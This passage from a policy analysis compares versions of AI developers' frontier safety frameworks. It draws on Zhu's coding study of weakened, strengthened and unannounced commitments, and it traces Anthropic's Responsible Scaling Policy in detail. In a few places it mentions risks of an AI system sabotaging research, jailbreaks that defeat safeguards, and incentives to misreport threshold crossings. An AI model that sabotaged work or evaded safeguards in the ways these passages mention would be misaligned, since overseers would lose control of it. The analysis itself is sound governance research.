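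The finding may still be correct, but it is about how the texts changed, and the index supports it with expert opinion rather than a comparison of old and new clauses.

The grades barely reflect the retreat. Anthropic and Meta, two of the four developers that the reviewers faulted, received higher framework grades than in December 2025. Reviewers credited Anthropic with detailed definitions and risk tiers, an officer in charge of the policy, and outside review of its Risk Reports, and they praised Meta's analysis of how attacks might unfold. Those strengths seem to have outweighed the weaker pause clauses. The reviewers' comments on pausing suggest that Anthropic's commitments had loosened, though its rise from C+ to B- would probably give the opposite impression on its own.

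### A rubric and a scorecard

Keeping the marks separate would avoid that problem. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung of GovAI proposed a way to do so in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, published in September 2024, three months before the first index. They set out seven criteria in three groups:

- **Effectiveness:** whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it (credibility and robustness).
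- **Adherence:** whether the company is likely to follow it (feasibility, compliance and empowerment, which concerns whether the people responsible have the authority and resources they need).
- **Assurance:** whether outsiders can check (transparency and external scrutiny).

Each criterion gets its own grade, from A for a "gold standard" to F for "substandard", so a company could earn an A for transparency and a D for compliance. The rubric includes 21 indicators that describe what graders should look for. The proposal also describes ways to collect the grades, through surveys, audits or Delphi studies, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the group answered, and then revise their own answers. It does not grade any company. The rubric influenced the first index, whose framework sheet has sections headed "Adherence" and "Assurance", but the panel still combined everything into one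 grade.

AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, takes a third approach, scoring each company in several categories and weighting the categories to produce a total. Because one rater chooses the weights, the scores are likely to be more consistent than a changing panel's, but they depend more on one person's priorities. The scorecard covers what companies do to prevent extreme risks as well as what they promise in their frameworks, so a high total is only indirect evidence of firm commitments. The Future of Life Institute uses the site's record of published safety research in its "Existential Safety" domain, but not to grade frameworks.

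According to the same edition, AI Lab Watch was last updated on 15 September 2025, and AI Safety Claims, a companion site by Stein-Perlman, on 1 September 2025. Of the five developers in the grades table, only OpenAI still has the framework that was in force in September 2025.

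## Tracing each commitment from one version to the next

A grade cannot show whether a developer has loosened its promises, which requires comparing the old text with the new. Stelling and colleagues did this for only two of their twelve companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, and warned that without change logs outsiders can hardly tell whether a developer is adapting its framework or weakening it. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, but has not used the log to measure how often commitments get weaker.

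Zhu's *Silent Revision* supplies such a measure. It tracks commitments across twelve pairs of versions from seven developers, in a coding sheet of 710 rows. The rows are "commitment instances" rather than separate commitments, because the same commitment can appear in several pairs. A commitment in xAI's August 2025 framework, for example, appears twice, once in the comparison with the previous version and once in the comparison with the next. Zhu later rechecked about a third of the rows and revised the study, so the figures here come from the revised version.

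### How the tracing works

Zhu began each comparison by listing the commitments in the earlier version. The list included every sentence whose grammatical subject was the developer and that either used a verb such as "will", "intend", "may" or "plan" or described a standing practice. Zhu excluded definitions, descriptions of risks, other people's duties and reports of past tests.

For each commitment, Zhu looked for the passage in the later version that governed the same kind of practice and the same object, even if the developer had renumbered or moved it. Where the later framework had no such passage, Zhu checked the developer's companion documents. Zhu then searched the later version for commitments that had no predecessor. Every commitment received one of six outcomes:

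- "Retained" means that nothing material changed, though the wording may have.
- "Strengthened" means that the commitment became more demanding in at least one respect, such as a broader scope or a lower threshold.
- "Weakened" means the opposite. Microsoft, for example, used to promise a discussion of possible improvements every six months and now promises one at least every twelve.
- "Removed" means that no counterpart survives, as with Anthropic's earlier statement that in some circumstances "we will delete model weights".
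- "Relocated" means that the commitment survives only in a companion document or in a section of non-binding recommendations. Anthropic's plans for security audits, for example, survive only in its Frontier Compliance Framework.
- "Added" means that the earlier version had no counterpart.

A change counts as material if it affects any of Zhu's six aspects of a commitment, from scope to consequence. The four-rung ladder of verbs covers only one of these aspects, strength. A developer that replaces "will" with "aim to" moves down a rung, which weakens the commitment.

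Zhu rejected two other methods besides tracking the verbs alone. Counting every edit would mix changes in obligation with changes in wording. Scoring each version against an outside list, such as SaferAI's 65 criteria, would miss changes to commitments that the list doesn't cover.

The totals depend partly on the coding rules. When a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu coded it as weakened and flagged it as mixed. For example, Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models at its High risk threshold, but the new text also requires "strong additional evidence" that the mitigations can withstand attack.

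It can also be hard to decide whether a new commitment is the counterpart of an old one. Naver's first framework aimed to evaluate systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Its 2026 version dropped this schedule and relies on an impact assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards. Zhu first coded the old commitment as removed and later as weakened. Someone else could reasonably call the new measures a substitute that is neither clearly weaker nor clearly stronger.

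### Results for the twelve pairs

The table gives the direction of the material changes in each pair. The weakening share leaves out additions.

| Version pair | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Weakening share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 93% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 74% |
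| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 73% |
| xAI 10 February to 20 February 2025 | 1 | 0 | n/a | 100% |
| xAI February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | n/a | 63% |
| xAI August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | n/a | 25% |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | n/a | 71% |

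xAI added 22 commitments across its four revisions.

Developers materially changed 306 earlier commitments, and they weakened, removed or relocated 230 of these (75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 80%). The rows in the table add up to 307 because Zhu's study has a small inconsistency in Google DeepMind's move from version 2.0 to 3.0. It lists 17 weakenings and 7 strengthenings, which makes 24, but gives a total of 23. The pooled share rounds to 75% either way.

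Most of these commitments became looser without disappearing. In the eight version pairs outside xAI, Zhu coded 148 commitments as weakened, 31 as removed and 8 as relocated. Some commitments lost a numerical threshold. For example, xAI used to require a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK before deploying a system, but now applies a general standard of acceptable risk.

In nine of the twelve pairs of versions, most changes weakened commitments. The exceptions were Google DeepMind's move from 3.0 to 3.1, Meta's revision, and xAI's December 2025 revision, which involved only four changes. The 100% weakening rate for xAI's first pair is even less informative, because it is based on a single change.

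#### How far the 75% depends on the coding and the sample

The rule for mixed changes raises the share. Without the 54 changes Zhu flagged as mixed, it falls from 75% to 70%. If every mixed change counted as a strengthening, it would be 58%. Excluding relocations leaves it at 75%.

The share depends somewhat more on which developers are included. Anthropic accounts for 117 of the 306 changes, and leaving it out lowers the share to 67%. Leaving out Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI raises it to 78%. The confidence interval is probably too narrow because it treats the changes as independent, when those within one revision are made by the same people at the same time.

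Weakening was slightly less common after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It occurred in 78% of the pairs whose later version appeared before that date and 72% of those whose later version appeared after it. The second group includes Meta's revision and Google DeepMind's 3.1, so the difference may be due more to which companies revised their frameworks than to the law.

We also don't know what share to expect. Zhu notes that no theory predicts equal numbers of weakenings and strengthenings. An early framework full of specific promises might well lose some of them as its developer learns what works. The 75% therefore describes what happened, but does not by itself show that developers acted badly. It also doesn't measure how much protection the public lost, because every row counts equally. Microsoft's change to less frequent discussions counts as much as Anthropic's replacement of its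 original promise to pause scaling when it could not meet its own safety requirements.

### Meta's revision and the choice of denominator

The weakening share ignores commitments that a developer kept or added. Of the 49 commitments in version 1.1 of its framework, Meta weakened 11, strengthened 13 and kept 25 without a material change. It also added 57. The 11 weakened commitments are 46% of those weakened or strengthened, 22% of all those in version 1.1, and 14% of those weakened, strengthened or added.

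| Share of... | Meta 1.1 to 2 | OpenAI Beta to 2 | All twelve pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier commitments that changed materially | 11 of 24 (46%) | 30 of 32 (94%) | 230 of 306 (75%) |
| All earlier commitments | 11 of 49 (22%) | 30 of 41 (73%) | 230 of 536 (43%) |
| All material changes, including additions | 11 of 81 (14%) | 30 of 42 (71%) | 230 of 480 (48%) |

The first row is the weakening share, and the other two follow from Zhu's counts. OpenAI's revision is mostly weakening on all three measures. Meta's result depends much more on the measure used. Meta weakened almost half of what it changed, but about a fifth of its old commitments.

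Someone who relied on a promise in the old framework will probably care most about the share of all earlier commitments, which is the chance that the developer weakened a promise picked at random. Across all twelve pairs, that chance was 43%. The weakening share is better for judging whether a developer tends to strengthen or weaken its commitments when it changes them.

The share of all material changes is the hardest to interpret because it treats each addition as if it offset a weakening. Some additions are substantial. Meta announced version 2 as "significantly updated and more rigorous" and pointed to new reports on the safety of its models and a new section on loss of control. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* firmly commits the company to a "preparedness report" for each closed or open release of a frontier model, covering the risk assessment, test results and reasons for deployment.

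But additions can be discretionary, because Zhu counts "may" and "consider" as commitments. The number of additions also depends on how a developer writes. One new practice can produce several rows, as in Meta's passage on preparedness reports, where several sentences beginning "We will" cover what a report must contain and when Meta must update it. A developer can also add text that weakens an old promise. OpenAI's version 2 added a footnote saying that models derived from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, and Zhu coded this as a weakening.

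For these reasons I wouldn't subtract Meta's 11 weakenings from its 57 additions and treat the difference as progress. The counts show that version 2 covers far more than version 1.1, and that Meta altered about half of its old commitments, strengthening some and weakening others.

### Which changes the developers announced

Zhu also measured how many changes the developers disclosed. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision (a change log, marked-up copy or announcement) would learn about it. On the strict reading, the account has to make clear that the commitment changed and in which direction. On the lenient reading, it only has to name the commitment or the group it belongs to. Microsoft's change log includes "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which counts as disclosure on the lenient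 reading but not on the strict one, because it doesn't make clear that the discussions became less frequent.

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so these results cover the other eight pairs. On the strict reading, developers left 64% of 392 material changes unannounced, and on the lenient reading 30%. They were also less open about weakenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings went unannounced, against 52% of strengthenings. The gap runs the same way in seven of the eight pairs, the exception being Anthropic's move from 1.0 to 2.0.

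The gap narrows to 33% against 30% on the lenient reading. Developers seem to have mentioned loosened areas about as often as tightened ones, but were less likely to say that they had loosened them.

Commitments about governance, such as who makes decisions, accounted for 86 of the 480 material changes, more than any other kind. On the strict reading, 78% of these governance changes were unannounced, also the highest share of any kind. All of these rates depend on how finely Zhu divided the text. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the overall strict rate fell from 64% to 49%.

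### The pairs that Zhu did not trace

The seven developers' published versions make nineteen pairs, but seven of these are missing from the 710 rows. Six are Anthropic's: 2.0 to 2.1, 2.1 to 2.2, and the four revisions from 3.0 to 3.4. The seventh is Google DeepMind's 1.0 to 2.0.

Anthropic published a marked-up copy for every missing revision except 2.0 to 2.1. Because these copies show every change in the text, Zhu recorded no unannounced changes in those five pairs of versions and did not trace them all. This is reasonable for measuring disclosure, but it does not show whether the commitments got stronger or weaker.

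Zhu did trace one of the five, Anthropic's move from 3.0 to 3.1, as a separate check. Of the 61 commitments, Anthropic retained 56, weakened four and added one. Including this pair would leave the pooled weakening share at about 75%, but it would lower the share of all earlier commitments that developers weakened. The other small revisions might also lower that share if Anthropic kept most of its text in them. The twelve pairs include Anthropic's two largest rewrites and none of its minor updates, so a typical revision may change less of the policy than these pairs suggest.

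The missing Google DeepMind pair is a bigger gap. Zhu's rows for the company start at version 2.0, so they provide only a partial test of one Future of Life Institute reviewer's claim that Google DeepMind voided its earlier pause commitments.

Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA have no pairs because each has published only one labelled version. The study has only one OpenAI pair, and the rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that Constantin reported would provide a second.

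### Who did the coding

A system using Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, compared both versions of each framework and produced all 710 rows, each with the passages compared, a reason for the code and a confidence rating. It rated 120 rows as low confidence. Zhu then reviewed 244 rows individually, including every low-confidence row with a material change, and altered four outcomes. Zhu spot-checked 45 of the other 466 rows, made one correction and accepted the rest.

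To test the coding, Zhu had the same Claude model repeat it in full three times without seeing the earlier codes. On 249 rows, at least one run's code differed from the existing one. Zhu re-examined those rows, and a model then coded them again without seeing the results. Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, separately coded a sample of fifty rows.

The table gives the agreement in each check as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The last column covers only changes for which the developer published an account.

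| Check | Is the change material? | Outcome | Was it announced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three repeat runs, compared with one another | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, each compared with the final codes | 0.94 and 1.00 | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.59 and 0.60 |
| Blind recoding of the 249 disputed rows, compared with Zhu's re-examined codes | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

The two sets of codes agreed on 93% of the disputed rows, so the 0.43 makes agreement look worse than it was. It is low because nearly all of those rows were material changes, and chance alone would have produced high agreement.

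The weakening share is more reliable than the finding about unannounced changes because it depends on only the first two columns, while the other finding depends on all three. It also changed less when Zhu corrected the codes. The re-examination altered 43 outcomes, and the later review altered another eight. These corrections moved the pooled weakening share only from 77% in the first version of the study to 75%, but cut the lenient unannounced rate from 53% to 30%.

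These checks mostly measure whether Claude models apply Zhu's rules consistently. The models all come from the same family and could share the same mistakes, such as treating a vaguer sentence as weaker when a lawyer would read it as equivalent. Zhu was the only human coder, and had also written the rules and expected a particular result. Having a second person code independently using the same rules would be a better test.

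Using Claude also raises a conflict of interest, because Anthropic's policy is in the sample. The results show no obvious bias in Anthropic's favour, since Claude and Zhu coded 88% of Anthropic's changes as weakenings, against 67% for the other developers. This comparison doesn't rule out that Claude missed some of Anthropic's weakenings. Zhu has published the coding sheet with the old and new passages side by side, so readers could recode Anthropic's 117 changes by hand.

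## Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026 and the dispute over version 3

Anthropic has published more versions of its framework than any other developer. Zhu counted 117 material changes to existing commitments across the two rewrites, versions 2.0 and 3.0. Of these changes, 103 weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Most of the argument about the rewrites concerns one promise.

In version 1.0, Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. When someone complained online that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Anthropic employee Evan Hubinger cited this sentence and replied that the conditions were "very clear". Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the sentence from that exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical post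 of April 2026.

### Version 2.0 and the charge of a step backwards

Anthropic published version 2.0 in October 2024. In the changelog, Anthropic called the new approach more flexible and said it was maintaining its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic kept the promise to pause but rewrote most of the rules for when it would apply.

| Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Anthropic's reason |
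|---|---|---|
| Full testing at least every three months | Every six months | The shorter cycle made teams test often at the expense of testing well |
| 1% of compute spent on drawing out a model's abilities; a sixfold buffer before the next threshold | Match the effort of a likely attacker; give informal estimates of future progress | Specific methods go out of date, and the science cannot yet support a precise buffer |
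| Tests chosen in advance, with board approval | An affirmative case that the model is far enough from each threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
| Detailed list of ASL-3 safeguards | Standards that the safeguards must meet | Understanding of risks and safeguards will improve |
| Ability to replicate autonomously triggers stricter safeguards | The same ability triggers more testing and faster preparation | At that level the ability does not call for ASL-3 |

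Anthropic also tightened parts of the policy. It added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development and introduced reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards.

SaferAI called the revision a "step backwards". It objected mainly that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions, so the public had to trust the company on matters it could previously have checked.

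Both sides agree that the new safeguard rules were "less prescriptive", as Anthropic itself described them. They disagree about whether the old numbers were worth keeping. Anthropic had a fair case for dropping some of them, because nobody knew how to test reliably for a sixfold buffer.

But the numbers had a use that Anthropic's reasons don't address. Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic admitted four lapses in following version 1.0:

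- It had finished one round of tests three days late.
- It had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer.
- Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.
- It had changed its autonomy tests without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage arguably required.

Anthropic could easily identify the first two lapses because version 1.0 contained a deadline and a number. Anthropic then doubled the interval to six months and dropped the buffer. An outsider would now struggle to show that an "informal estimate" had fallen short of a requirement. SaferAI's criticism is right on this point, even if six months is the better interval.

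Anthropic published descriptions of its planned ASL-3 controls on its website but labelled them "non-binding". The controls included decoy model weights to catch intruders and a rule that several people must authorise access to the real weights.

### Versions 2.1 and 2.2

Anthropic presented version 2.1, of March 2025, as a minor update that clarified which thresholds would need safeguards beyond ASL-3. The update added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the AI research threshold into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research and a higher one for dramatically accelerating the rate of scaling.

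The same revision dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. Anthropic replaced this with a general commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, because capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Hubinger had relied on the old promise in the exchange about pausing, citing "a commitment to develop conditions that will halt scaling after ASL-3". Anthropic recorded the change in the policy's changelog, but the summary on its updates page mentions only the new commitment.

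Version 2.2, of May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard, which sets out how Anthropic must protect model weights from theft. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats Anthropic had to protect against, and version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger required many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably defeats the safeguards) would bring this about more easily than theft. It added that the danger from automated AI research came mainly from sabotage by the AI system itself.

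That may be a sound reading of the risk, but it also made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model. The count of 103 does not include versions 2.1 or 2.2.

### What version 3.0 replaced

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. In its announcement, Anthropic blamed a combination of three problems:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial had not settled the matter.
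- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Policy had instead shifted toward competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose. Instead, it separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry, which it said it "cannot commit to following" alone.

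At the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, for example, Anthropic will on its own apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and will send policymakers recommendations on detecting such threats early. It recommends that the industry go further, and that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security near RAND's Level 4, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, describes as protection against theft by states. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 had required Anthropic itself to adopt safeguards beyond ASL-3 at a similar threshold.

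| Subject | By version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | No training or deployment "unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", in two situations that depend on competitors |
| AI research threshold | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic"; above it, "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
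| Safeguards above ASL-3 | Required at higher thresholds, though largely undefined | Recommended to the industry |
| Case that Anthropic has mitigated the risks of automated research | Required at the lower research threshold | Recommended to the industry, at the single new threshold |
| Security audits | Commitments in the policy | Commitments in the Frontier Compliance Framework |
| Outside review | Expert input on capability and safeguard assessments | Public review of a Risk Report, compulsory only for a significantly redacted report on a highly capable model |

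Anthropic's handling of the lower research threshold looks awkward. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But it said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required judgments "more subjective than we would like", so it published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold. The timing does not show that Anthropic did this to avoid the consequences of crossing it. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose comments Mowshowitz reproduces, dated internal discussion of a policy like version 3 to January 2025, more than a year earlier.

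Zhu notes that Anthropic's account of the revision does not connect the old security audit commitments to the compliance document that now holds them. The policy itself still requires an outside review of Anthropic's compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedure, "not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had published a Risk Report on time without judging how good Anthropic's security was.

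### What version 3.0 added

Williams and Freund see the Roadmap and the Risk Reports as compensation for the lost promises. The two documents bind Anthropic to different degrees. Anthropic must maintain the Roadmap and report whether it met the Roadmap's non-binding goals. However, it promises only that it "will strive" not to make those goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them.

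The requirements for Risk Reports are firmer. Each report must cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal model that adds significant risk, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If it defends a decision partly by arguing that other developers' models already pose similar risks, it must also describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. However, Anthropic makes all these assessments itself.

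When outside review is compulsory, Anthropic must give reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board, and ask for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish anything, including criticism of the company, except confidential information. In February, Anthropic said that none of its models yet required such a review, though it was running pilots.

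By Zhu's count, Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26, leaving only 9 of version 2.2's 69 commitments without a material change. Anthropic was open about the main change and its reasons but much less so about the details, and this time it published no marked-up copy. On the strict reading, it left 58 of the 86 material changes unannounced and gave no hint at all of 27, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need safeguards stronger than the baseline.

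### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. It highlighted two changes in version 3.1, the clearer research threshold and the reminder that it may pause whenever it likes, and said they left the substance largely intact. But four of the five material changes that Zhu found weakened the policy, and a reader without the marked-up copy would have missed two of the five, again on the strict reading.

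Version 3.2 strengthened outside scrutiny by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Under version 3.0, Anthropic only had to consult the board and the Trust when it selected reviewers. Anthropic must now also brief the Trust regularly. The Trust can request a review even when the policy doesn't require one, which partly makes up for the narrow conditions under which review is compulsory.

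Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in version 3.3. In February, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors cause damage far beyond that of "past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Version 3.4, now in force, lowers the required damage to consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". But the model must now "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such a project needs, so that a well-funded team would no longer have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

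This could make the threshold easier or harder to reach, depending on the model. A model that greatly helped experts with an extremely destructive weapon, without replacing the specialists, might have crossed the February threshold but not the July one. Under Zhu's rules, the revision would probably count as a weakening with a "mixed" flag.

The research threshold moved in a similar way. In February, a model met it if Anthropic determined that the model "could compress" two years of progress into one. Anthropic has since narrowed this route with the conditions on causes and further acceleration. It also measures the doubling against both the rate it would otherwise predict and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. But it has added the second route, which covers models that could replace its research staff and does not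 require progress to double.

### Whether the old promise was already conditional

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, published a personal defence of it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the day of release. He wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had always warned that the company "might revise away key commitments" if other developers did not hold to similar ones. Williams and Freund similarly write that a footnote in the old policy, which they call an "escape clause", made all of Anthropic's commitments "conditional in principle".

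Karnofsky's "always" fits some versions better than others, and it is too strong for the period from September 2023 to October 2024. Williams and Freund quote the clause in version 1.0 that allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Their example is a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent, where AI itself would help in the defence. A rival company that merely had weaker safeguards would fall far short of that description.

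Version 2.0 broadened the clause a good deal. It applied if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might" then lower its own requirements, on the reasoning that its contribution to the total risk would be small. It also undertook to acknowledge the overall danger and to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. (Mowshowitz quotes the clause in slightly different words, but the substance is the same.)

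Anthropic's list of the most notable changes in version 2.0 mentions neither competitors nor this clause. A reader who relied on the changelog would have been assured that the commitment on adequate safeguards still stood. The changelog entries for 2.1 and 2.2 don't suggest that Anthropic altered the clause, so it presumably remained in place until February 2026.

Karnofsky is right that the policy already contained a competitor clause when Anthropic rewrote it. Even so, the change to version 3.0 was not small, for two reasons.

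Version 3.0 reversed the default for cases where Anthropic has a model that crosses the research threshold, lacks adequate safeguards, and cannot tell whether any rival is close behind. Under version 2.2 it had to stop, because the exception applied only if a rival had passed the threshold or was about to. Under version 3.0 it may continue, because the duty to delay requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Mowshowitz similarly writes that Anthropic used to describe an emergency exit and is now willing to reach dangerous thresholds first.

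Version 3.0 also narrowed the range of dangers that could require a delay. Previously, any threshold that called for stronger safeguards could require one, including the threshold for weapons. Both delay clauses in version 3.0 apply only to "highly capable" models, and Anthropic currently judges that only by how much a model can speed up AI research. A model that fell short of that standard but could help someone develop a novel biological weapon would not trigger either clause, even if Anthropic were years ahead. Williams and Freund do not discuss this change, and neither does Mowshowitz, though it may be the larger loss.

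Version 3.0 does set stricter procedures for Anthropic to follow when it decides to go ahead. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to acknowledge the danger and argue for regulation. Version 3.0 replaces that duty with disclosures in Risk Reports about competitors and advocacy, and it also requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any report that relies heavily on competitors' risks.

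### Whether Anthropic was right to drop it

Karnofsky argues that, whatever the old text allowed, rigid commitments do harm when nobody knows enough to choose them well. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would reach the old policy's highest thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect model weights from states by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down to much the same effect. He expected that a company pausing alone would look alarmist and encourage its rivals.

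He also thinks the pressure distorted Anthropic's judgment, because staff who knew that declaring a threshold crossed would halt the company had a reason to find that it hadn't been. He argues that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable, which is why he credits the old policy with the company's progress against jailbreaks.

This is a serious argument, and its point about incentives is probably the strongest part. An if-then commitment relies on the developer to report honestly when the condition has been met, and the more burdensome the promised response, the less one should trust that report. Version 3.0 reduces the incentive to misreport but does not remove it, because Anthropic still decides whether a model is highly capable. That decision still matters for both delay clauses and for compulsory outside review.

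Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to favor it, in a piece that gives their own views and not necessarily GovAI's. They consider three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have rewarded arguments that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and added other measures. They prefer the third option because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow.

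They also argue that the change lost the scrutiny that breaking a public promise would have drawn and the credible warning that a pause would have sent to everyone else. They doubt that a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits unacceptable risk but defends deployment would cause the same reaction. In their view, other companies may copy the weaker promises and leave out the new reports. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own without much burden, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability.

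Their three options leave out one that Karnofsky discusses, which was to draft the new policy but keep the old one until Anthropic needed the exception. He writes that this would not have been obviously wrong, but he leans against it, giving more weight to the daily burden of planning around standards that the company didn't expect to meet. Someone who values the chance that the promise might have held will weigh that burden differently, and I don't think the available evidence is enough to settle the question.

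Mowshowitz agrees that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise, but objects that Anthropic benefited from an impression it did not correct. Oliver Habryka, a critic he quotes, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast". Some people inside Anthropic support the critics on what readers could reasonably have believed. Karnofsky concedes that the original gave too strong an impression of unilateral commitment. Thomas goes further, writing that the text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments", and that this deserved criticism.

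Mowshowitz concludes, "From this point, there are no commitments, only statements of intent." That misdescribes the wording of version 3.0, which contains many firm provisions, such as the schedule for Risk Reports. The criticism has some merit if it means that the wording may not last, but it would then apply equally to every framework that its developer can revise. Karnofsky replies that revising the policy was never easy. He began pushing for version 3 in February 2025, and it took a year. The board must approve changes, in consultation with the Trust. These procedures slow revisions, but none would let an outsider prevent one.

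Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on open risk reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the decision, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that the company had made a U-turn.

The Future of Life Institute sided with the critics in its summer 2026 index and asked Anthropic to reverse course on pausing. Anthropic could do so in several ways. Restoring version 2.2 would bring back the duty to pause by default, but also the broad competitor clause and higher safeguards that Anthropic never properly defined. Restoring version 1.0 would bring back the narrower emergency clause and the numerical testing rules, including the sixfold buffer that Anthropic says it cannot measure. Anthropic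 could instead keep the Risk Reports and add a clause requiring it to delay unless it had evidence that a less careful rival was about to overtake it. That would answer much of the criticism of the default, though Karnofsky would presumably object that it could still force a pause that nobody at the company thought wise.

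## Revisions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Anthropic announced and publicly defended its largest retreat. The other large developers gave fewer reasons for their revisions, and xAI gave none, so most of the evidence comes from comparing the old wording with the new.

### OpenAI

OpenAI replaced its beta framework with version 2 in April 2025. By Zhu's count, it weakened, removed or relocated 30 of the beta's 41 commitments, strengthened 2 and added 10. OpenAI's twelve-item change log makes 18 of these 42 changes clear, hints at 14 and omits 10.

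#### The rule for releasing a model

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after adding safeguards. It wrote that only models with "a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed", and that it would continue developing a model only if that score was high or below.

Version 2 has no second rating. OpenAI now asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its Safety Advisory Group judges this from a report on how well they work. In the change log, OpenAI calls re-running capability tests on a safeguarded model a "flawed approach". That is probably right. A model that refuses dangerous questions will do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, but its score doesn't show what happens once someone gets around the refusals. (The beta tried to allow for this by testing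 the "worst known case".)

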